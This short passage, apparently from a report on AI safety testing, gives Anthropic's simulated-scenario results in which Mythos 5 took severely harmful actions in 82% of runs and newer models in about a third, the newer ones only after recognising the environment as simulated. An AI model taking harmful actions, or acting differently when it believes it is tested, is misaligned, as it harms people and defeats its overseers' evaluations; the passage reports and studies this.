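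These scores and Anthropic's comparisons with newer models come from simulated scenarios. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the tests can't establish how often they would make the same mistake on real systems.
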